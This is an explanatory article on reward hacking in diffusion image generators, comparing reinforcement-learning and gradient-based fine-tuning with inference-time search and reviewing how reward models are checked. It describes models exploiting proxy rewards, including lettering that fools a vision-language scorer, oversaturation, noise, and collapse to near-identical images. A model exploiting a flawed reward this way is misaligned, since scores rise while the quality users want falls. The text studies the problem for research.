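# Reward hacking in diffusion models: fine-tuning compared with inference-time search

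## What do fine-tuning and search each optimise, and when does a higher score count as hacking?

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides each step. Training teaches the model to imitate a large collection of captioned images, but even a good imitation includes ugly pictures and pictures that leave out half the prompt, which users don't want. Developers therefore often push a trained model's images toward higher scores from a reward model, a function that rates images as a stand-in for human judgement. They can use fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights, or inference-time search, which leaves the weights frozen and uses extra computation on each image to find one that scores well. With either method, the score can rise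 while the images get worse, which is usually called reward hacking or over-optimisation.

### From noise to image

Training runs in the opposite direction to use. One takes a real image, adds Gaussian noise in small amounts until nothing of the picture remains, and trains a network to predict the added noise from the noisy version. Generation then reverses the process. In the notation of Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the sampler draws a starting array x_T from a standard Gaussian and then, for t = T down to 1, draws

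x_{t−1} ~ N( μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I ).

Here c is the prompt, θ is the network's weights, μ_θ is the network's estimate of a slightly cleaner image, and σ_t sets how much fresh noise is added at that step. The last array, x_0, is the image. Some samplers set σ_t to zero, in which case the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image. The number of steps can be chosen. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

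Stable Diffusion follows this outline but denoises a compressed code, the latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. It also uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights θ, so the change affects every later image. Policy-gradient fine-tuning, as in DDPO, uses only reward values, while reward backpropagation, as in DRaFT and AlignProp, passes the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps into the weights. Search keeps θ frozen. Noise optimisation uses the reward's gradient to adjust the starting noise x_T or the fresh noise added at later steps. Selection-based search needs no gradient. Its simplest form, best-of-n, draws n finished images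 and keeps the highest scorer, while more elaborate versions keep or copy promising half-denoised images during sampling. Clark and colleagues illustrate a practical drawback of search with DOODL, which optimises x_T. It has no training phase, but it must repeat the whole optimisation for every prompt and every reward.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) instead adjusts the numerical encoding of the empty prompt, leaving both the weights and the noise unchanged.

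### The reward models

Five reward models recur in this literature, and four of them are built on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to place a picture and its matching text close together in a shared vector space. CLIPScore is the scaled similarity between the CLIP vectors of an image and its prompt, and uses no human ratings. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear model on top of the CLIP image vector. Black and colleagues report that it was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and that the highest-rated images are mostly artwork. The predictor does not receive the prompt, so it does not penalise a beautiful image for showing the wrong thing.

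ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 learned from comparisons between images made for the same prompt. The standard recipe, as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set it out, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers image a to image b for prompt c as

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(c, a) − r(c, b)])),

and training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. An absolute score therefore means little by itself, and a gain of 0.05 on one reward model has no fixed exchange rate with a gain of 0.05 on another.

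The table combines these facts with accuracy figures that Liu and colleagues compiled from several papers. Accuracy is the percentage of image pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the image people preferred, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Built on | Learned from | Uses the prompt | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | captioned images only | yes | 54.3 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
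| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 176,000 ratings of images | no | 57.4 | 72.6 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image–text network | 136,892 annotations from an annotation company (ImageRewardDB) | yes | 65.1 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,747 choices by 6,394 users of a web app (Pick-a-Pic) | yes | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices by 57 hired annotators (HPD v2) | yes | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |

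PickScore and HPSv2 each outperform the other four scorers on the dataset they were trained on. Outside its own dataset, HPSv2's preference differs from people's on about one pair in three. The aesthetic predictor beats ImageReward on HPD v2 even though it doesn't use the prompt, which suggests that many of the choices in that dataset depended more on appearance than on content.

These accuracies were also measured on ordinary images, so they may not hold for the unusual images that optimisation produces. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) distinguishes nominal reward, the number that the reward model returns, from genuine reward, the quality that number should track. Fine-tuning can quickly exploit the nominal reward by moving beyond the support of the data distribution, to kinds of images that are rare or absent in the data.

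### The target that both routes share

The standard way to keep an optimised model near familiar images is to charge it for distance from the base model, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over images,

KL(p‖q) = E_{x~p}[ log p(x) − log q(x) ].

The divergence of p from q is the average, over images drawn from p, of the logarithm of p's probability divided by q's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when p and q are the same, and it grows without limit as p puts weight on images that q almost never produces. It is not symmetric, so swapping p and q can change its value. A severe loss of variety can produce only a small divergence. For example, a model that keeps only one tenth of the base model's output has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the base.

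Write p_base for the base model's distribution, r(x) for the reward of image x and β for the price, in units of reward, of one nat. The regularised objective is

J(p) = E_{x~p}[r(x)] − β KL(p‖p_base).

To find the p that maximises it, define

p_target(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's images and makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log p_target(x) − β log p_base(x) + β log Z. Put this into J(p), and the terms in p_base cancel:

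J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p_target).

The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when p equals p_target. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

This is the reward-tilted distribution, which is the base model's distribution with each image's probability multiplied up or down according to its score. But it is ideal only relative to the reward. Suppose 1% of the base model's images have a flaw that raises their score by five points, and all other images score the same. At β = 5, flawed images make up 2.7% of the target, which lies 0.01 nats from the base. At β = 1, the flawed share is 60% and the distance is 2.1 nats. At β = 0.5, the share is 99.6% and the distance is 4.6 nats. These shares are for the exact target, so even a method with no training or sampling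 error would produce mostly flawed images if β were low enough.

Fine-tuning aims to change the network so that its ordinary samples follow this target. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts with maximising expected reward, then adds the KL term because the result may drift too far from the pretrained model. This gives the formula above. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for search. It treats best-of-n, beam search, gradient guidance and Sequential Monte Carlo (which carries several half-finished images forward and duplicates the promising ones) as approximate ways of drawing from p_target with frozen weights.

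Search gets there, in principle, by correcting each denoising step. The corrected probability of moving from x_t to x_{t−1} is proportional to the base model's probability times exp(v(x_{t−1})/β), where

v(x_t) = β log E_base[ exp(r(x_0)/β) given x_t ].

The soft value function v summarises the rewards of the images that the base model would go on to make from a half-finished state. Computing it exactly would mean finishing every possible image from that state, so each search method uses a substitute, often the reward of a one-step guess at the final image. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also needs the value function, as *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) observes, and usually estimates it from trial completions, with high variance.

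In practice, search and fine-tuning do not always produce the shared target, p_target. Kim and colleagues divide search methods into those that try to sample from p_target and those that try to maximise it. Even in theory the results differ, because sampling returns the target's full range of images while maximising returns only its peak. In fine-tuning, adding a KL term does not automatically produce p_target. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that the obvious way of adding one leaves a bias. The distribution of starting noise stays the same, so the tilt only reweights images that share the same starting noise, and noise that leads only to poor images is still used as often as before. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that the bias vanishes when the finished image is independent of the starting noise. Otherwise the method must also change the distribution of starting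 noise, as *Psi-Sampler* (2025) does for search by tilting it toward noise with a high predicted reward.

Many well-known methods have no KL term. DDPO maximises only expected reward, as does DRaFT in its basic form. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) places DDPO at the zero-temperature limit of the shared target, which here means β going to zero. In that limit, the factor exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β) between any two images with different scores tends to infinity or zero, and all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring images. The base model then matters only by ruling out images to which it gives zero probability, and it rules out almost none, because a Gaussian step gives some density to every possible latent. If such a method stays near the base model, that is because of where training started and how soon it stopped.

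### When a higher score counts as hacking

Definitions of reward hacking agree that the score rises but differ on what else must happen. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, require that optimising an imperfect proxy makes performance on the true objective worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) applies the term when scores increase but people find the images lower in quality or see undesirable patterns in them. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) requires only that the score rises without a corresponding improvement in perceptual quality. This broader definition is more useful because it also covers the period when the score keeps rising but the images have merely stopped improving. Liu and colleagues describe a typical course in which true performance first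 rises and then falls as the model moves away from its starting point, so early gains can be real before hacking begins.

Whether a higher score counts as hacking depends on what the score is meant to measure. Kim and colleagues rewarded smaller file sizes when they ran Direct Noise Optimisation (DNO), which adjusts the sampler's noise, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average file shrank from 81 to 30 kilobytes, while the ImageReward score fell from 0.34 to −1.54. This is severe hacking if the aim was a small file that still looked good, but not if the aim was only a small file, because file size measures that exactly.

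No one has an exact measure of human preference, so researchers rely on indirect checks. The easiest is a held-out reward, a second reward model that the optimiser never used. When Kim and colleagues made PickScore the target, DNO raised it from 0.218 to 0.289. Among the held-out rewards, HPSv2 rose from 0.279 to 0.290 and ImageReward from 0.34 to 0.40, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.23 to 5.08. DAS, a Sequential Monte Carlo method, raised PickScore only to 0.258 but raised ImageReward to 0.87 and the aesthetic score to 5.38. This suggests that DNO over-optimised PickScore, but the rewards have no common scale, so the results don't show by how much.

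A held-out reward also helps only where its errors differ from those of the target. HPSv2, PickScore, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor all encode the image with CLIP, so none of the four can penalise a fault that CLIP's vectors leave out. Hong and colleagues tested something close to this with 202 pairs of images. One image in each pair was free of structural faults, and the other had a fault such as a duplicated limb or a warped object. The human preference score (HPS) rated the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, so it rated the faulty image higher more often than not. ImageReward, which uses a BLIP backbone, rated the clean image higher in 68%.

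Image-quality scorers from outside the CLIP family did no better (MANIQA reached 39% and DeQA 51%), so a shared backbone is probably only part of the problem. The same problem appeared in training when Hong's team trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, on HPS. The aesthetic score rose along with HPS while colours became oversaturated and prompt accuracy fell, so a held-out check based on the aesthetic predictor would have passed that run.

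Win rates come closer to the definition. People or a vision-language model compare the optimised image with another one for the same prompt and pick the better. Human studies tend to be small. Kim and colleagues had 16 participants and 800 evaluations. The participants ranked DNO slightly ahead of DAS (average ranks 2.04 and 2.15, lower being better), whereas the held-out aesthetic and ImageReward scores suggest the opposite order.

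Model judges are cheaper than human judges and can look for specific faults. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a Qwen3.6-27B judge to check for faults such as unrequested garbled text, which is visible in a single image. A drift toward photorealism, even where the prompt asks for a cartoon, is hard to recognise from one image, so the judge also receives the frozen base model's picture for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that such judges can favour an image for its position in the comparison, and that the quality of the underlying model limits their verdicts. Whether the judges are humans or models, a win rate on single images also fails to measure variety, so a generator that keeps making the same excellent picture can win every comparison.

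Prompt fidelity is how well an image matches its prompt, which a purely aesthetic reward ignores. An object detector can check whether the requested things are present, or a question-answering model can estimate how likely it is that the image shows what the prompt describes, as in VQAScore. These scores depend little on how well anything is drawn, since a warped tennis racket still counts as a tennis racket. On Hong's 202 image pairs, the detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score 143 times, and a language-model-based alignment scorer did so 149 times.

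The common measure of diversity is LPIPS, a distance between two images computed from the internal features of a neural network and weighted to match human judgements of similarity. Its average over images made from the same prompt with different noise falls toward zero as the outputs become nearly alike. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned on the aesthetic predictor with 45 animal names as prompts, they saw the images improve at first and then become near-copies of one high-scoring picture. LPIPS doesn't measure quality, and random speckle can raise it. A moderate fall doesn't necessarily mean hacking, because the tilted target is usually narrower than the base distribution.

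The last common check is the distance between a set of optimised images and a set from the base model. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) describes each set by the mean and covariance of its features in an image classifier, Inception-V3, and measures the distance between the two resulting Gaussians. CMMD replaces the classifier with CLIP and drops the Gaussian assumption. Both need many images, which is impractical for search methods that spend minutes on each one, and neither takes the prompt into account. They also don't distinguish improvements, such as correctly drawn hands, from faults, such as glitter added to every image. Because CMMD uses CLIP features, it can miss the same faults as the CLIP-based rewards.

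## How does reinforcement learning on reward values distort a diffusion model?

In policy-gradient fine-tuning, the current model generates a batch of images, a reward model scores them, and a weight update makes the denoising steps that produced the high-scoring images more likely. Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), from Black and colleagues, is the standard early method of this kind. Its 2025 successors for newer image models keep the same structure and have similar problems.

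### How DDPO turns scores into weight changes

Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of what a model did, so it needs a formula for that probability. There is no practical formula for the probability of a finished image, because it would have to add up every denoising path that could have produced the image. Black and colleagues avoid this problem by treating denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy array, (c, t, x_t), and the action is the next array, x_{t−1}. The policy, the rule that chooses actions, is the model's step distribution p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c). The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the finished image, r(x_0, c).

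Each step draws from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its log-probability is exact:

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant.

The log-probability of a whole path is the sum of these terms plus that of the starting noise, which does not depend on the weights. Differentiating the expected reward then gives the score-function gradient, also called REINFORCE:

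∇_θ J = E[ Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c) ].

For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability is proportional to x_{t−1} − μ_θ, which is the random noise the sampler added. If the image scored well, the update moves the predicted mean toward that noise, and if it scored badly, away from it. Black and colleagues first standardise each reward against a running mean and standard deviation for its prompt, so "well" means better than the model's recent images for the same prompt. All 50 steps of an image receive the same score, so the method relies on averaging over many images to distinguish the steps that raised the score from those that didn't.

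The reward enters DDPO's formula only as a multiplier. DDPO never has to differentiate the reward, so it can train on an image's JPEG file size or on a score that another program computes from text.

The score-function gradient is valid only for images made with the current weights, which allows one update per batch. To get more out of each batch, Black and colleagues multiply each term by the importance ratio

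ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_θold(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where θ_old are the weights that made the images. They make 256 images per round and update the weights four times. The estimate becomes inaccurate as θ moves away from θ_old, so they add clipping, a device from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). With A as the standardised reward, each step contributes

min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ).

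Once a step behind a good image becomes more than 1+ε times as likely as before, making it even more likely adds nothing to the objective. Similarly, making a step behind a bad image less likely adds nothing once it is less than 1−ε times as likely as before. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, which is very small for reinforcement learning. This clipping restrains change only within a round. The next round starts from the new weights, so small changes can add up to a large one.

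### How a rare exploit becomes common

DDPO can reinforce only images that the current model samples. Black and colleagues encountered this limit with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", which the base model never drew successfully. They thought training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no successful images to reward. The model improved on the prompt only because it learned from other animals and activities in the same run.

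The same limit applies to exploits, but an exploit needs to appear only a few times before training starts to amplify it. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates, and each round multiplies the odds of the flaw by 1.1. At first the flaw appears about once in every four batches of 256. After 73 rounds, or roughly 19,000 images, it appears in half the images. The growth rate is invented, but Black and colleagues' runs continued to 50,000 images, which is long enough for this sort of compounding.

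DDPO can end at pictures that the base model would almost never make, probably because it moves toward them gradually. Each denoising step adds fresh noise, so some images in each batch are slightly grainier or flatter than the rest. If those images score higher, training shifts the model's average toward them, and the next batch varies around the new average.

### What each reward produced

Black and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fixed the image size at 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depended only on how well an image compressed. They also tested reward-weighted regression, which retrains the model on its own samples and gives more weight to those with high rewards. DDPO reached higher rewards than this method on all three tasks: making files smaller, making files larger, and raising the aesthetic score.

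When Black and colleagues rewarded a diffusion model for large files, it added sharp edges and high-frequency noise, which JPEG compresses poorly. With further training, it lost all recognisable content and produced only noise. When they rewarded small files, it removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever was left. Training on the LAION aesthetic predictor turned naturalistic animals into drawings, which fairly directly reflects the raters' preference for artwork. These pictures also make the model look better than later checkpoints would, because the researchers hand-picked the last checkpoint before visible deterioration.

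To reward prompt fidelity, Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each image, then used BERTScore to measure how similar the description was in meaning to the prompt. The prompts paired 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The images came to follow their prompts much more closely, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not explicitly favour that style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly be cartoons in the base model's training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. The drift would be an exploit only under the second explanation, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

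The counting experiment gave a clearer case. For prompts such as "six turtles", the model learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA read the lettering as the count, which made this a typographic attack. The model didn't need to learn to write correctly, because marks that resembled the words were enough to fool LLaVA.

The effects of fine-tuning spread beyond the training prompts. The model trained for aesthetic score on 45 animals also scored higher on 38 unseen animals and, to a lesser degree, on objects such as toasters and chairs. Black and colleagues present this as useful generalisation, but an unwanted style could presumably spread in the same way.

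Black and colleagues also made one quantitative check for hacking. They trained a single Stable Diffusion 1.5 model on ImageReward with four prompts: a green rabbit, four wolves in a park, a dog and a cat, and a dog on the moon. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and kept the LAION aesthetic predictor as a held-out reward. The aesthetic score for the wolves had begun to fall within 25,000 reward queries, while images at 20,000 queries still looked good. They considered the over-optimisation neither severe nor unreasonably fast. The test is small, with 50 images per prompt at each point, and the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so it could give a high score to a beautiful picture with three wolves instead of four.

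### Does the training algorithm cause the hacking?

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of overoptimization in the training algorithm as well as in the reward model, and proposed two biases. The first is DDPO's inductive bias, an assumption built into the learning method. They argue that it fits diffusion badly because the model builds an image over many steps while the reward covers only the last. The second is primacy bias, a learner's tendency to overfit its earliest experience.

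Their method, temporal diffusion policy optimisation (TDPO), gives each step a reward of its own. A small network called the critic looks at the half-finished image through the reward model's encoder and predicts the final score. The reward at that step is

T(x_t, c) = R(x_0, c) − R_φ(x_t, c),

the actual final score minus the critic's prediction. A step therefore earns credit when the image turns out better than the critic expected from that point. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a similar subtraction, called a baseline, to make gradients less noisy. The critic learns only from final scores, however, so it can't recognise a flaw that the reward model overlooks.

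TDPO also updates the weights 100 times per epoch, compared with twice in the DDPO code that Zhang and colleagues used. To separate the effect of update frequency from TDPO's other differences, they also ran DDPO with 100 updates per epoch. DDPO then learned faster and showed more reward hacking.

TDPO-R adds a step that gives the critic's active neurons new random weights every ten epochs. Zhang and colleagues call a neuron dormant if its activation averages zero over the inputs, and active otherwise. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had recommended resetting dormant neurons, but here that made hacking worse. Resetting all the critic's neurons also made it worse, though by less, while resetting just the active ones reduced it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that active neurons carry the primacy bias and that dormant ones act as a restraint. This fits their results but remains an interpretation,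 because they don't show how a neuron with no output restrains the image model, and their published settings list only one random seed per method. Resetting active neurons in the image model itself didn't help, because the model forgot what it had learned.

In the main comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was fine-tuned on one reward and scored on a second, held-out reward. The held-out reward was ImageReward for aesthetic training, PickScore for HPSv2 training, and HPSv2 for PickScore training. At equal training reward, TDPO and TDPO-R kept the held-out score higher than AlignProp and both versions of DDPO did. The aesthetic run gave the same result on eight unseen animals. ImageReward is the most informative check because PickScore and HPSv2 share a CLIP backbone.

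In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AlignProp gave every animal the same painted style at an aesthetic score of about 7. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". Black and colleagues' DDPO had instead turned animals into drawings, with the same reward, base model and list of animals. Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA matrices rather than the full network, which may explain the difference, but the reward alone did not determine the exploit. DDPO builds on whichever high-scoring images a run happens to sample, so some variation in the exploit is to be expected.

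A later comparison contradicts the TDPO results. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score near 6.0, then compared them on other metrics. Their method, SGPO, adds staged rewards to DDPO. It rewards early steps for moving away from the starting noise, middle steps for the aesthetic score and controlled exploration, and late steps for staying near the base model's output. In the table, higher is better except for FID, and PickScore is on a scale about a hundred times larger than in Kim and colleagues' results.

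| Model | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore | LPIPS diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.514 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 21.29 | 0.646 | – |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 20.99 | 0.601 | 95.15 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 21.31 | 0.517 | 101.4 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 21.56 | 0.653 | 49.36 |

In tests by Yan and colleagues, DDPO raised the aesthetic score by half a point but slightly lowered every held-out reward and diversity. TDPO beat DDPO on PickScore but did much worse on ImageReward and diversity. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse with ImageReward, although they used a different base model and trained to higher aesthetic scores. Yan and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. TDPO's advantage over DDPO is in doubt until an outside group repeats the comparison.

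SGPO's low FID should also be discounted somewhat. The table gives no FID for the base model, which suggests that the base model's images were the reference set, and SGPO's late-stage reward directly pushes its outputs toward those images. The gains on ImageReward and PickScore are harder to discount.

### The same problem in flow models

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are flow models. During training, a noisy array is a straight-line mixture of an image x_0 and pure noise x_1,

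x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1,

and the network learns to predict the direction x_1 − x_0. The usual sampler follows that direction without adding noise. Each step then has only one possible outcome, which leaves a policy gradient no probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, solve this by adding noise at every step during training, which makes the steps Gaussian again.

Both methods take their learning rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from language models. For each prompt the model makes a group of G images, and image i receives the advantage

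A_i = (R_i − group mean) / standard deviation.

*CANDOR* (2026) points out that Flow-GRPO's code uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, and that a score therefore matters only relative to those of other images for the same prompt. Even if a whole group looks worse than the base model's images, training still pushes the model toward the group's highest scorer.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, measured what this does to image quality. They re-ran Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, both without the KL penalty that Flow-GRPO normally includes to limit hacking. The training rewards were GenEval (a rule-based test of object counts, colours and positions), the accuracy of written text in the image, and PickScore. As a check, they averaged HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward (a score from a vision-language model), after scaling each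 so that the base model equals 1. The last column gives the same average for their own modified method, which reached nearly the same training score in each case.

| Base model and method | Training reward | Before | After | ImageReward, before and after | Quality average | Quality average with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.06 → 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
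| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.06 → 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.06 → 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.01 → 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.01 → 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Training on GenEval or on text greatly raised the training score but lowered the quality average every time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, training for text also cut the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52, meaning that the model got more objects wrong. As training went on, lettering took up more and more of the picture, until little remained of the scene described in the prompt. DanceGRPO's images developed horizontal and vertical stripes. Wang and colleagues found that the hacked model fixed the layout too early in denoising, with only the main subjects (a dog and a table,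 say) and little around them. It also failed to remove residual noise in the last steps.

The PickScore run is the most troubling because its faults didn't show in the held-out scores. All three scores rose, and the quality average reached 1.16, but different starting noise produced almost identical faces, and bodies had distorted proportions. An average of single-image scores can't detect faces that repeat across images. It could in principle detect a distorted body, but HPS and ImageReward often missed such faults in the image pairs that Hong and colleagues tested.

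Wang and colleagues trace much of the damage to clipping. Write Δμ for the difference between the old and new predicted means at a step, ε for the noise that the sampler drew (not the clip range), and s for the standard deviation of the step. The importance ratio then satisfies

log ρ_t = −‖Δμ‖² / (2s²) − (Δμ · ε) / s.

The noise term averages to zero, so the average of log ρ_t is negative. The ratios therefore tend to be below 1, and few of the denoising steps that produce high-scoring images have ratios that reach the upper limit, where clipping would stop further reinforcement. In the Flow-GRPO logs, no ratio exceeded the upper limit at any of the eight denoising steps. Ratios below the lower limit were common, but only at the final step.

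The logged shares are better evidence than the formula, because a limit that no step reached can't have restrained anything. The average of log ρ_t, by contrast, is negative for any model whose weights have changed, including language models, because it equals minus the KL divergence between the old and new step distributions, measured on the old model's samples. DDPO also has Gaussian steps and used the same clip range, so its clipping may have the same weakness, but Wang and colleagues tested only the two flow methods.

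GRPO-Guard removes the negative shift, evens out the spread of ratios across steps, and rescales the gradients, whose size had varied about twentyfold between steps. It also used a lower learning rate than the baseline, so some of the benefit may come from smaller updates. Quality ended slightly above the base model's on FLUX.1-dev, but still 11% below it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with GenEval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't remove errors in the reward model.

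Rewarding each step separately doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking either. *DenseGRPO* (2026) estimates a reward for every denoising step, much like TDPO, and outperforms Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev when both train on PickScore. With GenEval as the reward, it counts objects more accurately but sometimes makes worse-looking images, and training on text has a similar drawback. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), reports that late in training with GRPO methods, scores usually keep rising while artifacts appear and colours become oversaturated.

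Janus-Pro is a useful comparison because it has no denoising steps. When Hong and colleagues trained it with an object detector as the reward, it made simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, much like the sparse layouts that Wang and colleagues saw after GenEval training. Warped and duplicated objects appeared under every reward they tried, including a combination of the detector and HPS. Mismatched denoising rewards and Gaussian clipping can't explain those faults, which suggests that the reward models cause them.

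Changing the reward also had a large effect. Hong and colleagues added a reward called ArtifactReward, in which a vision-language model answers a question about unrealistic artifacts. They used about 200 example images to refine the question. On the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.55 before training to 0.47. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58 as the exaggerated colours became less pronounced.

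## What changes when the reward's gradient is sent into the weights?

DDPO uses only the score of each finished image, so it has to sample images to discover which changes raise the score. Most reward models are neural networks, so the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel can be computed directly. Reward backpropagation carries this gradient back through the sampler into the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues report that their method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), maximised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) presented AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. It took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that DDPO took about 23 hours to reach on the same four GPUs. With faster training, the model also starts producing images that the reward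 model overrates sooner.

### The path from reward to weights

DRaFT normally uses a sampler that adds no fresh noise after the starting array x_T. Write each noisy array as a mixture of image and noise, with a_t as the weight on the image and b_t as the weight on the noise. At each step the network predicts the noise, ε_θ, which gives a guess at the finished image:

x̂_0 = ( x_t − b_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ) / a_t.

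The sampler then mixes this guess with slightly less of the predicted noise:

x_{t−1} = a_{t−1} x̂_0 + b_{t−1} ε_θ(x_t, c, t).

Every operation here is differentiable, so the finished image x_0 is a differentiable function of the weights θ. DRaFT maximises the average of r(x_0, c) over prompts and starting noise. By the chain rule, the gradient for one image is a sum with one term per step:

∇_θ r = Σ_t (∂r/∂x_0) · (J_1 J_2 ⋯ J_{t−1}) · (∂x_{t−1}/∂θ).

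The matrix J_s = ∂x_{s−1}/∂x_s describes how a small change to the array before step s alters the array after it. The term for the first of 50 steps contains a product of 49 of these matrices, while the term for the last step, t = 1, contains none.

Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that computing the whole sum naively would take about a terabyte of GPU memory. Both teams therefore train only LoRA matrices and use gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In AlignProp, checkpointing cut memory use from 512 to 15 gigabytes.

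Several variants keep only part of the sum. DRaFT-K sends the gradient back through only the last K denoising steps. DRaFT-LV, for "low variance", modifies DRaFT-1 to get more information from each image. It adds a little noise back to the finished image, repeats the last denoising step, and sums the reward gradients over several such copies. With two copies, it needed about 10% more computation than DRaFT-1 and learned roughly twice as fast.

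*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReFL (reward feedback learning) before DRaFT and AlignProp, along with the reward model ImageReward. ReFL stops sampling at a random late step, scores the one-step guess x̂_0 instead of a finished image, and sends the gradient through that single step. Xu and colleagues chose the range of steps by scoring these guesses throughout a 40-step run. All guesses scored low up to step 15, and ImageReward could generally separate good images from bad ones only after step 30, so they train on steps 30 to 40. They also mix in ordinary diffusion training on captioned images to prevent rapid overfitting to the reward.

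AlignProp scores the finished image and sends the reward's gradient back through the last K denoising steps, with K drawn at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The k-th step from the end contributes to about 1 − k/50 of updates, so the last steps nearly always contribute and the earliest rarely do.

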